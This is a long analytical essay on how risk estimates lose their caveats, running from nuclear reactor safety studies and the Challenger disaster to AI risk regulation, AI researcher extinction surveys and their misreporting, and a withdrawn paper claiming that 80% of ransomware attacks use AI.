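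This directly addressed citation drift, but it did not work on the press. *The New York Times*, according to Bartel, announced that the agency had revoked its support for the "Safety Study", and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the agency had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. Neither account distinguished the study's summary from its method.

### Three Mile Island

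Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators took a light in the control room to mean that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. They also thought there was too much water in the cooling system, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone.

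The accident gave the study's defenders a strong argument. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The team had also found that human error contributed heavily to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was neglecting both small leaks and human error.

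The defense has limits. Bartel notes that the team had analysed a different reactor design and had not foreseen operators shutting off pumps they needed. The finding also did not prevent the accident, because the regulator had not acted on it. The regulator had also not acted on a warning in plain words from one of its officials, who pointed out the danger of operators shutting off needed pumps in January 1978, after a similar valve stuck open at another plant.

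The headline number is harder to rescue. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the study's figures implied that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that US plants had run. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* also found the accident consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that kind. Both were presumably using a wider category than core melts. At one in 20,000, the chance of a core melt in 400 reactor-years is only 2%, and later inspections showed that about half the core had melted. One melt in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one in 70 to one in 16,000. The study's estimate is just outside that range, although its own factor of five would bring it back in. (Stopping the count just after an accident also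 makes the rate look somewhat too high.)

Other evidence supports the estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends the power industry's own assessment, argues that the results could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably too pessimistic. In 1990 the regulator published a new analysis of five plants, using 15 more years of data, and found similar but somewhat lower risks. Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, has since called the study's frequencies "more or less right". Even so, the regulator was right to disown the estimate in 1979, because nobody then had the evidence to know that it was roughly correct.

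Ranking the accidents required less evidence than estimating their probabilities. In one type of reactor, a check valve problem contributed most to the risk of a meltdown, and engineers had dealt with it by the time Lewis's group reported. Even if every probability in the study had been ten times too low, that valve would still have been the first thing to fix.

### The shuttle

NASA's managers had a reassuring number with much less analysis behind it. According to Bartel, the agency tried fault trees in the 1960s but backed away because the results were so uncertain. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential inquiry, wrote *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle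 and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman compared these figures with the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights, or one in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate slightly below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. NASA officials had argued that the shuttle's reliability must be close to perfect because it carried people, and Feynman asked whether they meant that it was or that it ought to be.

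NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'. The managers' figure was a round number, so false precision doesn't explain why it was wrong.

### Trust in numbers

Historians have asked why organisations rely on figures and fixed procedures, and whether doing so makes them more truthful. In *Objectivity* (2007), Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace mechanical objectivity to 19th-century scientific picture atlases. Earlier illustrators had drawn an ideal plant or skeleton, correcting the flaws of individual specimens, but later scientists came to distrust those corrections. The physicist Arthur Worthington, for example, spent almost 20 years drawing splashes of liquid as neat, symmetrical shapes. When he photographed them in 1894, he saw that they were irregular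 and realised he had been ignoring this. Scientists like Worthington used mechanical procedures to guard against their own wishful thinking.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter attributes a different motive to government officials, arguing that they adopt rules and figures mainly because outsiders distrust them. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Experts with a secure position can appeal to their own judgment, but those whom opponents can easily attack need a procedure that seems to give the same answer whoever follows it.

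His best-known evidence compares two groups of engineers. The French state engineers who planned roads, bridges and railways in the 19th century were excellent mathematicians, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, worked out how to measure the public benefit of a bridge. But they came from the country's most selective schools and belonged to a respected elite, so they could treat such calculations as an aid and settle most questions among themselves.

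The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and levees, was far more exposed to opposition. Railways and power companies fought its projects, and rival agencies wanted to build some of the same dams. A 1936 law allowed federal flood control only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Over the following decades, the Corps and its rivals developed increasingly detailed rules for putting a price on those benefits. Porter argues that political weakness drove them to do this, since the French already had the mathematics.

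The Atomic Energy Commission fits this account well. In the 1960s its engineers relied on cautious designs and their own judgment of which accidents were credible. They turned to a full probability study once courts, senators and other agencies stopped accepting that judgment. But the study didn't restore trust. Congress abolished the agency before the final report came out, and Wellock writes that public support for nuclear power declined throughout the 1970s.

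In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and what can happen once checking becomes routine. Auditors can't easily judge whether a doctor or teacher does good work, so they tend to check whether the organisation has a system for monitoring quality. The organisation then puts its effort into records that auditors can inspect. Outsiders may feel reassured without learning much about the work itself, and outside audits of AI companies carry the same risk.

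### Objections

Some people want numbers because they are useful. In 1953, a statistician at General Electric proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the chain of small failures that would lead to it. He was working on reactors that made plutonium for weapons and had little public opinion to win over. Porter could reply that distrust was still involved, because an outside committee of scientists was pressing the company for proof of safety. But distrust doesn't explain why Levine kept using the Reactor Safety Study to look for weak regulations after it had failed to reassure the public.

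Rules can also restrain favouritism. A junior official who has to refuse a powerful politician's dam is in a stronger position with a failed cost-benefit test than with a personal opinion. The test also gives the losing side something specific to challenge. A French citizen who suspected the state engineers of favouring another region had much less to challenge. Officials can still inflate the benefits, but critics can then look for the inflated figure.

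The shuttle supports this objection, because more mechanical objectivity would have helped NASA. The managers' estimate of one in 100,000 did not come from a fixed procedure, and it was wrong by a factor of about 1,500. The most mechanical estimate available, a count of earlier rocket failures, was wrong by a factor of less than three.

### What AI rules ask for

If Porter is right, AI developers should be turning to numbers, since they face suspicion from governments and the public. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not require numerical risk estimates. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and they may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format. The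 code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact.

Words are therefore enough to satisfy the code, and an official who reads "unlikely" can't tell what probability is meant, just as readers of Sherman Kent's "serious possibility" couldn't. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code also requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts disagree on what they are.

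California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The 50-person and $1 billion thresholds are not false precision, because legislators were choosing where a legal duty begins rather than estimating anything. But the thresholds cover only the size of the harm. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000, and the act does not require developers to publish a probability.

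A legal limit on probability would be hard to enforce. In the late 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff informally aimed to keep the chance of any one type of major accident to no more than one in 10 million per reactor per year. To confirm from experience, with 95% confidence, that reactors met this goal, they would have needed 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years with 1,000 reactors.

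Some researchers expect stricter demands in the United States. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, respond to a 2025 executive order and a White House action plan that call for AI systems "free from ideological bias". They want organisations to replace direct guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors. To judge the risk of biased decisions, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone had tested the system for bias, whether the application was new and how often incidents had occurred. Teams that want to release a product have a reason to underrate its risks, which is harder to do with documented facts than with opinions.

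However, the policies that Murphy and Matthews quote concern the output of AI systems and which systems the government should buy. Murphy and Matthews themselves extended the demand for objectivity to risk assessment. Their approach also still depends on judgment, because someone has to choose the factors and decide how to score them. For instance, Murphy and Matthews treat a system's autonomy as a factor in how much damage a failure does, although a system that acts without supervision may also fail more often. A record of past incidents can mislead too, since an organisation that never looks for bias will have none to report. This is close to Power's complaint about auditing.

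### Why developers still prefer words

AI developers mostly describe risk in words or capability levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 classes dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Like California's legislators, OpenAI quantified the size of a disaster but left its probability to judgment instead of setting a limit.

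There are good technical reasons for this. Rasmussen's team could list the ways a pump fails and look up how often pumps had failed. Jackson and colleagues argue that traditional risk assessment needs failures that engineers can specify in advance, while a language model can be used for almost anything and its errors can be hard to notice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most risk standards for AI date from before general-purpose systems, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set limits on capabilities but base decisions mainly on those limits, because the estimates are still too unreliable.

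Developers probably also have less admirable reasons. A company that put the risk from a new model at 1% would have to explain why it released the model, and the reaction to Hubinger's "more than 10%" shows how widely such a figure can spread. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lawyer might reasonably think "low" is safer to publish than a percentage.

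This is only partly what Porter would predict. Under scrutiny, developers have adopted written rules under which a test result can trigger extra safeguards, but they have avoided the probabilities that the Atomic Energy Commission sought. Jackson and colleagues describe a possible compromise. In their version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI, assessors trace each path to harm, place its risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. Lewis and colleagues gave regulators similar advice in 1978. Where data were inadequate, they recommended using the trees to map how accidents could unfold and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify".

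## Survey figures on extinction and the caveats they lost

AI developers rarely publish a probability of catastrophe, so people who want a number often quote a survey instead. In 2023, talks, essays and campaigns spread the claim that half of all AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher. The claim came from a real survey, but the survey's result was narrower, and most people who repeated it left out at least one caveat. Critics who tried to correct the claim also made mistakes.

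### The question behind the claim

The claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) replied.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. For one question, 149 people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another 162 people answered a variant that specified the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The famous claim is about this second group, whose median answer was 10%, so at least half of them answered 10% or more.

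The narrower question got the higher answer, even though extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggested that people may find a specific story more convincing than a general one, or that the gap arose by chance because different people answered each question. Chance could easily explain the gap, since with 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out that the median lies close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Most people answer in round numbers, so a few different respondents could double the median.

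For a broader question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 559 people who answered divided a total probability of 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, but a quarter of respondents gave it 0% and 48% gave it 10% or more. Only about 27% gave an answer in between, so the median was the midpoint of widely differing answers rather than a common view.

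### How the wording changed

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made the claim central to a popular talk. His version, quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, kept the loss of control but dropped "disempowerment" and attributed the views of the 162 respondents to AI researchers in general. The physicist Max Tegmark used a shorter version in an essay for *Time*. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes both versions. A campaign page from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, went further.

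| Version | Who | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Half of 162 respondents | 10% or more | Extinction or similar disempowerment, through loss of control |
| Harris's talk | Half of AI researchers | 10% or more | Extinction through loss of control |
| Tegmark's essay | Half of AI researchers | 10% or more | Extinction caused by AI |
| Future of Life Institute | More than half of AI experts | One in ten | Extinction caused by AI |
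| BroBible's headline | Half of AI researchers | "Could" | Extinction |

The table lists the versions from most to least complete and doesn't show who copied whom. "More than half" may come from the next round of the survey, in which the share was 51%.

Dropping "disempowerment" matters because people could survive a permanent loss of power. AI Impacts warns that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some of their comments mentioned other outcomes. The BroBible headline, however, probably understates the concern. If "could" means any chance above zero, about three quarters of the people who answered the broader question would agree with it.

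None of these versions has a deadline, and neither did the two extinction questions in 2022. Axios reported Hubinger's "over 10%" as a figure for the next decade, though other outlets changed the deadline to 2030. Because it has a deadline, his 10% is a much stronger claim than the survey's similar-looking number.

### Greenberg's citation network

Citation drift also happens in scientific papers, where authors are supposed to check their sources. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, which then damages them. He mapped the citations among English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim. The 242 papers and 675 citations he found formed 220,553 citation chains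 supporting it.

A number that large is a poor measure of the evidence. If ten papers cite one experiment, and ten later papers each cite all ten of those, 100 citation chains lead back to that experiment.

Greenberg identified several ways the claim had gained unfounded authority. One was citation bias. Four early experimental papers supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations. Another was amplification, in which papers with no new data repeated the claim. A third, which he called invention, included citing a paper's hypothesis as though it were a finding. The same distortions appeared in applications for US government research grants.

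The survey claim spread in similar ways. Campaigners chose the question with a median of 10% over the one with 5%. They could also have cited a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences, where the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2% and 524 of 2,652 people took part. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of its 2022 survey, including five in *The New York Times*, so a reader could see the result five times there and still have evidence from only one survey.

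The comparison is imperfect because there was experimental evidence against Greenberg's claim, whereas a later, much larger round of the AI Impacts survey produced similar medians.

### The 4% response rate

Sundin called the claim a "factoid" and objected that the question behind it had a response rate of only 4%, which he calculated by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 invitations. That understates the response rate, because AI Impacts never showed the question to most of the people who took part.

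If a pollster reaches 1,000 people and asks a random half about schools and the other half about hospitals, the 500 who weren't asked about schools haven't refused to answer. Asking fewer people makes the result less precise, but choosing them at random doesn't bias it towards either view. The main concern with the AI Impacts survey is the 83% of researchers who never replied.

Sundin's other criticisms are stronger. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had written of "over 700 top academics", roughly the number who took part in the whole survey. They had papers at two conferences and had not been selected for eminence. Sundin also pointed out that campaigners ignored the hopeful answers. On the broader question, 110 people gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 50 gave an extremely bad one that high a chance.

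### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 and invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. It wrote to about 20,000 people, offered payment, and heard from 2,778, which it reports as a 15% response rate. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results below in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
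|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if machines come to outperform workers at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Harris's "half" was therefore accurate for the respondents and the wording he had used. A difference of four percentage points between the second and third rows was enough to double the median.

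The paper itself makes a small error in describing the last column. Its summary describes the column as the share who gave "at least" a 10% chance, but a later passage describes most of the same figures as the share who gave more than 10%. The summary must be right, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would also have been above 10%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quoted the incorrect passage and also mistakenly called the 5% median a "mean". The mean on the broader question was 9%.

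Other outlets presented the median as a consensus among researchers. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, did not mention that they disagreed. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, and many of them gave it a much higher chance.

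The median can also stay the same while opinions change. On the broader question it stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, but the share of people answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Part of the fall may have come from AI Impacts inviting researchers from more venues, although those from the new venues held similar views to those from the original two.

The final paper came out in October 2025, so someone who cites it as a recent survey is describing opinions from two years earlier. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its page about the survey's methods still lists those results as "coming soon".

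### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. The second criticism is fair about the broader question. Someone who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of being disastrous if they do, puts the overall risk from them at only 2.5%. But the three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their medians were no lower.

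Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern. A single answer of 5% doesn't show which part of the argument a respondent doubts, as separate estimates for Carlsmith's six steps would.

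Other critics suspected that worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because they were worried about it.

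That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it raises doubts about what the 5% means. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what a busy researcher writes for "unlikely, but not negligible". AI Impacts replies that people who meant a tiny probability would have entered 0% or 1%. It also found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Neither point shows that anyone had a method for arriving at 5%.

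AI Impacts also argues that only a massive bias in who responded could explain its results. This is too strong for the exact median. On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5%. That gap of nine percentage points is not massive. The gap would have to be far larger to show that AI researchers mostly dismiss the risk. For example, the overall share would fall to 20% only if about 13% of non-respondents would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

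Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that AI Impacts had left out ethics conferences and speculated that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers, which addresses her concern about junior people but not the one about missing conferences.

The survey's tests of wording are a better reason for caution. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A different random group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, did not reach 50% until 2116. If such a small change in wording can move a forecast by 69 years, the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

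Expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it, either. The 2023 respondents gave AI less than an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem within ten years, but OpenAI's models solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026. Grace defends the figures only as rough estimates that can still refute the idea that nobody working in AI is worried.

### "Only 3%"

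A team at University College London thought that asking researchers for probabilities was the wrong approach, because it treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, and the paper's summary states that "only 3%" of AI researchers prioritise it.

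The researchers could name only one main worry, and even the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Privacy got 4.0%, which doesn't mean that the other 96% don't care about it. When the same researchers could choose several harms from a list, the use of data without consent was among their top three.

The 3% also depends on how the team divided the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Combining the categories for misuse and careless use gives nearly 25%, so the team's broader finding that more researchers worry most about what people will do with AI still holds.

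Headlines presented a finding about researchers' top concern as if it showed whether they worried at all. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) correctly refers to people's "top concern" in the line below its headline. It then describes the respondents as the people "actually building the systems", although 77% of them worked in universities or research organisations. Karanam, a member of the survey team, makes a similar leap in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The article correctly says that 3% were "most worried" about this threat, and Karanam acknowledges that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

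The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have felt this way in 2023. Of those who rated a list of dangers, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger.

Reports of the London survey's response rate also differ. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6% and AI Impacts gives 4%, though both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations.

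| People counted | Number | Share of invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the final analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

AI Impacts used the last row for the other survey but counted its own responses more generously, including everyone who entered any response in its 15%. About 14% of the people it invited reached its last question, so the fairest comparison is 14% with 5.3%. Its response rate is still much higher, but less than three times the other survey's instead of nearly four times.

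### What reached Parliament and government papers

British official documents on the same subject have often relied on words and famous names instead of surveys, and they lose caveats too. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords said that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had warned of "risks from non-human … AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The House of Lords Library's briefing for that debate gives the full quotation, which begins "potential future risks". It also includes his remark that he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype.

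The speaker then quoted a 2023 statement by scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He left out the end of the sentence, which places that risk alongside others "such as pandemics and nuclear war". He argued that AI should be *the* global priority, though he made clear that this was his own opinion.

He said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25%. Amodei had given that range in a 2023 podcast interview, but he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which could include disasters that humanity survives. In 2025 Amodei gave Axios a figure of 25%. The Library's briefing had given no percentages when discussing likelihood and reported only that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI escaping human control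 will become a significant risk.

Earlier government papers show what readers lose when officials describe expert opinion without numbers. A 2023 UK government report on the future of AI states that "many experts" consider existential risk very unlikely. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for an international summit that year, reports that many experts think a loss of control very unlikely and that many others are concerned about it. Its footnote for the sceptics cites one opinion article by two critics, and its footnote for the worried side names two eminent scientists and a statement signed by more than 100 AI professors. Neither footnote gives the number of experts who hold each view. The 2022 survey, despite its faults, would have helped, because a quarter of its respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance and almost half gave it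 10% or more.

Even a cautious phrase can change meaning when people explain it. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records a debate on a Lords committee's finding that existential risk had a "non-zero likelihood". One member told the House that this "apparently means a remote chance". "Non-zero" rules out almost nothing, but British intelligence analysts use "remote chance" for probabilities of up to about 5%. By that standard, the reassuring-sounding "remote chance" could describe the same belief as the survey's median of 5%, which made headlines around the world.

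### Tracing a claim back

To check a claim of this kind, a reader has to follow the citations back to the original survey and compare its question with the latest wording. In another example, BroBible reported that 36% of AI scientists in a survey believed AI could one day cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Grace and colleagues describe the source, a 2022 survey of researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences, in which 327 out of 6,323 people took part. Respondents had to agree or disagree that it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Someone who thought the chance was one in 200 could have given either answer.

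The comparison should cover who answered, what they had to assume, and whether a percentage counts people or measures a probability. The last check would have caught several of the mistakes above, because "5%" can be one person's estimate, the median of thousands of estimates, or the share of people who hold a view. The survey's date matters as well as the paper's. A reader should also check whether the authors still stand by the figure, since people can keep citing a number after its publisher has withdrawn the source, as they did with a claim about AI and ransomware.

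## The claim that 80 percent of ransomware attacks use AI

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper on how these gangs use AI, reported that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" and gave the exact share as 80.83% (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two researchers from MIT Sloan, a business school, wrote it with two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk. MIT Sloan took the paper down that autumn after security researchers ridiculed it. The figure had no sound basis even in the original paper, whereas the survey figures on extinction lost their caveats as other people repeated them.

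### How eight gangs became 80.83%

The percentage comes from dividing 2,272 attacks by 2,811. The 2,272 attacks are the total for eight gangs that the paper calls "AI-enabled", including LockBit with 815, RansomHub with 548 and Akira with 314. The paper presents the 2,811 as all recorded ransomware events but doesn't name the source of the records.

A later table in the paper lists attacks by ten gangs by year, and its 2024 column also adds up to 2,811. The total therefore covers ten gangs, not all ransomware. The 539 attacks that supposedly did not involve AI came from two of them, Play and Medusa. The text above the table describes all ten gangs as "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%.

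The paper also gives the period as 2024 in some places and 2023–2024 in others. The ten gangs made 5,562 attacks over the two years, so the published figures cover only 2024. This mistake hardly matters, because the same calculation for both years gives 81.5%.

Leaving out the other gangs matters much more. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* counted 85 active groups, with the top ten responsible for 56% of victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) reported that the top ten's share had risen to 71% by early 2026. If the paper's ten gangs had a similar share of attacks in 2024, its eight "AI-enabled" gangs made between 45% and 57% of the total. The share of all attacks driven by AI would be that high only if AI drove every attack by those eight gangs.

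### What counted as evidence of AI

Siegel and colleagues never say what a gang must do to count as AI-enabled. Their list of the eight gangs cites one source for each. The source for RansomHub is *#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners. It describes phishing, password guessing, known software flaws and widely available hacking tools, but never mentions AI. For LockBit, they cite an advisory that CISA (2023) announced in June 2023, so it can't show how the gang carried out its 2024 attacks. The source for Akira is a web article whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", the year after the attacks in the count.

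The evidence for FunkSec is much better. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) found detailed comments in perfect English in the gang's code, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The gang had also released a chatbot for criminal use and linked the development of its ransomware to AI. But FunkSec accounts for only 74 of the 2,811 attacks, and Check Point Research doubted many of its claimed victims because the gang had recycled some of the stolen data from older leaks.

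Siegel and colleagues also treat sophisticated behaviour as a sign of AI. They list LockBit's ability to switch off antivirus software as an example of AI-powered evasion, though CISA describes RansomHub's affiliates doing this with a standard Windows feature. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, malware that spread in 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

The figure depends on only ten decisions, one for each gang, though it looks like the result of examining 2,811 attacks. Changing a few of those decisions changes the figure greatly.

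| Gangs counted as using AI | Attacks in 2024 | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2,811 | 100% |
| The paper's eight | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| The eight without RansomHub | 1,724 | 61.3% |
| The eight without RansomHub and LockBit | 909 | 32.3% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

The last row isn't a better estimate of AI use, since other gangs may use AI without leaving such obvious traces. But the figures vary so widely that even the first digit of 80.83% is false precision.

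The table of yearly attacks has other problems. For 2023, it lists 34 attacks by FunkSec, which first appeared in late 2024, and 117 by RansomHub, which began in February 2024. The RansomHub attacks may belong to Cyclops and Knight, earlier names for the same ransomware.

### Counting the same hundred attacks

The choice of definition can produce a figure like 80% even when the records are perfect. Suppose five gangs make 20 attacks each, and in four of the gangs someone has used an AI tool at least once, perhaps to translate a ransom note. If every attack by those four gangs counts as using AI, the figure is 80%. Suppose also that AI played some part in 15 of the hundred attacks, and that 3 would have failed without it. The figure is 15% if only attacks involving AI count, and 3% if only attacks that needed it count.

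| What "AI-driven" means | Attacks counted |
|---|---|
| The gang has used AI for something | 80 |
| The attackers used AI in this attack | 15 |
| The attack would have failed without AI | 3 |

The first definition also depends heavily on a gang's size. Many gangs supply ransomware to affiliates, who choose their own victims and methods. If a gang has 50 affiliates, and each independently has a 5% chance of having ever used AI, the chance that at least one of them has is

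1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

Nearly every gang of that size would then count as AI-enabled, even though 19 out of 20 affiliates had never used AI. As AI becomes an ordinary office tool, the share counted as AI-enabled will approach 100%, whatever effect AI has on crime.

The strictest definition can instead understate AI's role. A gang that used to write ten phishing emails a day might send a hundred with AI's help. It wouldn't need AI for any particular email, but most of the resulting attacks would not have happened without it. The most useful way to judge the danger is to compare the attacks that happened with those that would have happened without AI. SaferAI tries to estimate that difference with its models, but nobody can count it directly.

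### The objections and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He said its description of almost every major gang as using AI was both unsupported by evidence and untrue. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as adding that companies responding to attacks still trace them to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

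Marcus Hutchins, who has tracked many of the named gangs for a living, wrote that the definition covered any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". The authors had not explained how they knew which gangs did. He also noted that several of the gangs had stopped operating before 2023. That objection applies to examples elsewhere in the paper, such as Maze and Conti, but not to the percentage, because all eight gangs in the count have attacks listed for 2024.

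Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* argues that the 80 percent claim is based on a mistaken assumption that any gang using AI was also using it to create malware. The leading gangs are already good at writing their own code, so AI is more likely to help them with tasks such as deceiving employees or researching targets.

The critics gave good reasons to reject the 80 percent figure, but they did not establish the true one. Researchers who track a gang can study its malware and messages, but they can't see every affiliate's use of a chatbot. The critics' claim that particular gangs did not use AI is therefore harder to prove than their claim that the paper had no evidence.

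MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", TechRadar reported. It also gave its article about the research a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. MIT Sloan added an editor's note to the revised article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, explaining that it had removed references to the working paper. It did not explain in either notice what was wrong with the figure.

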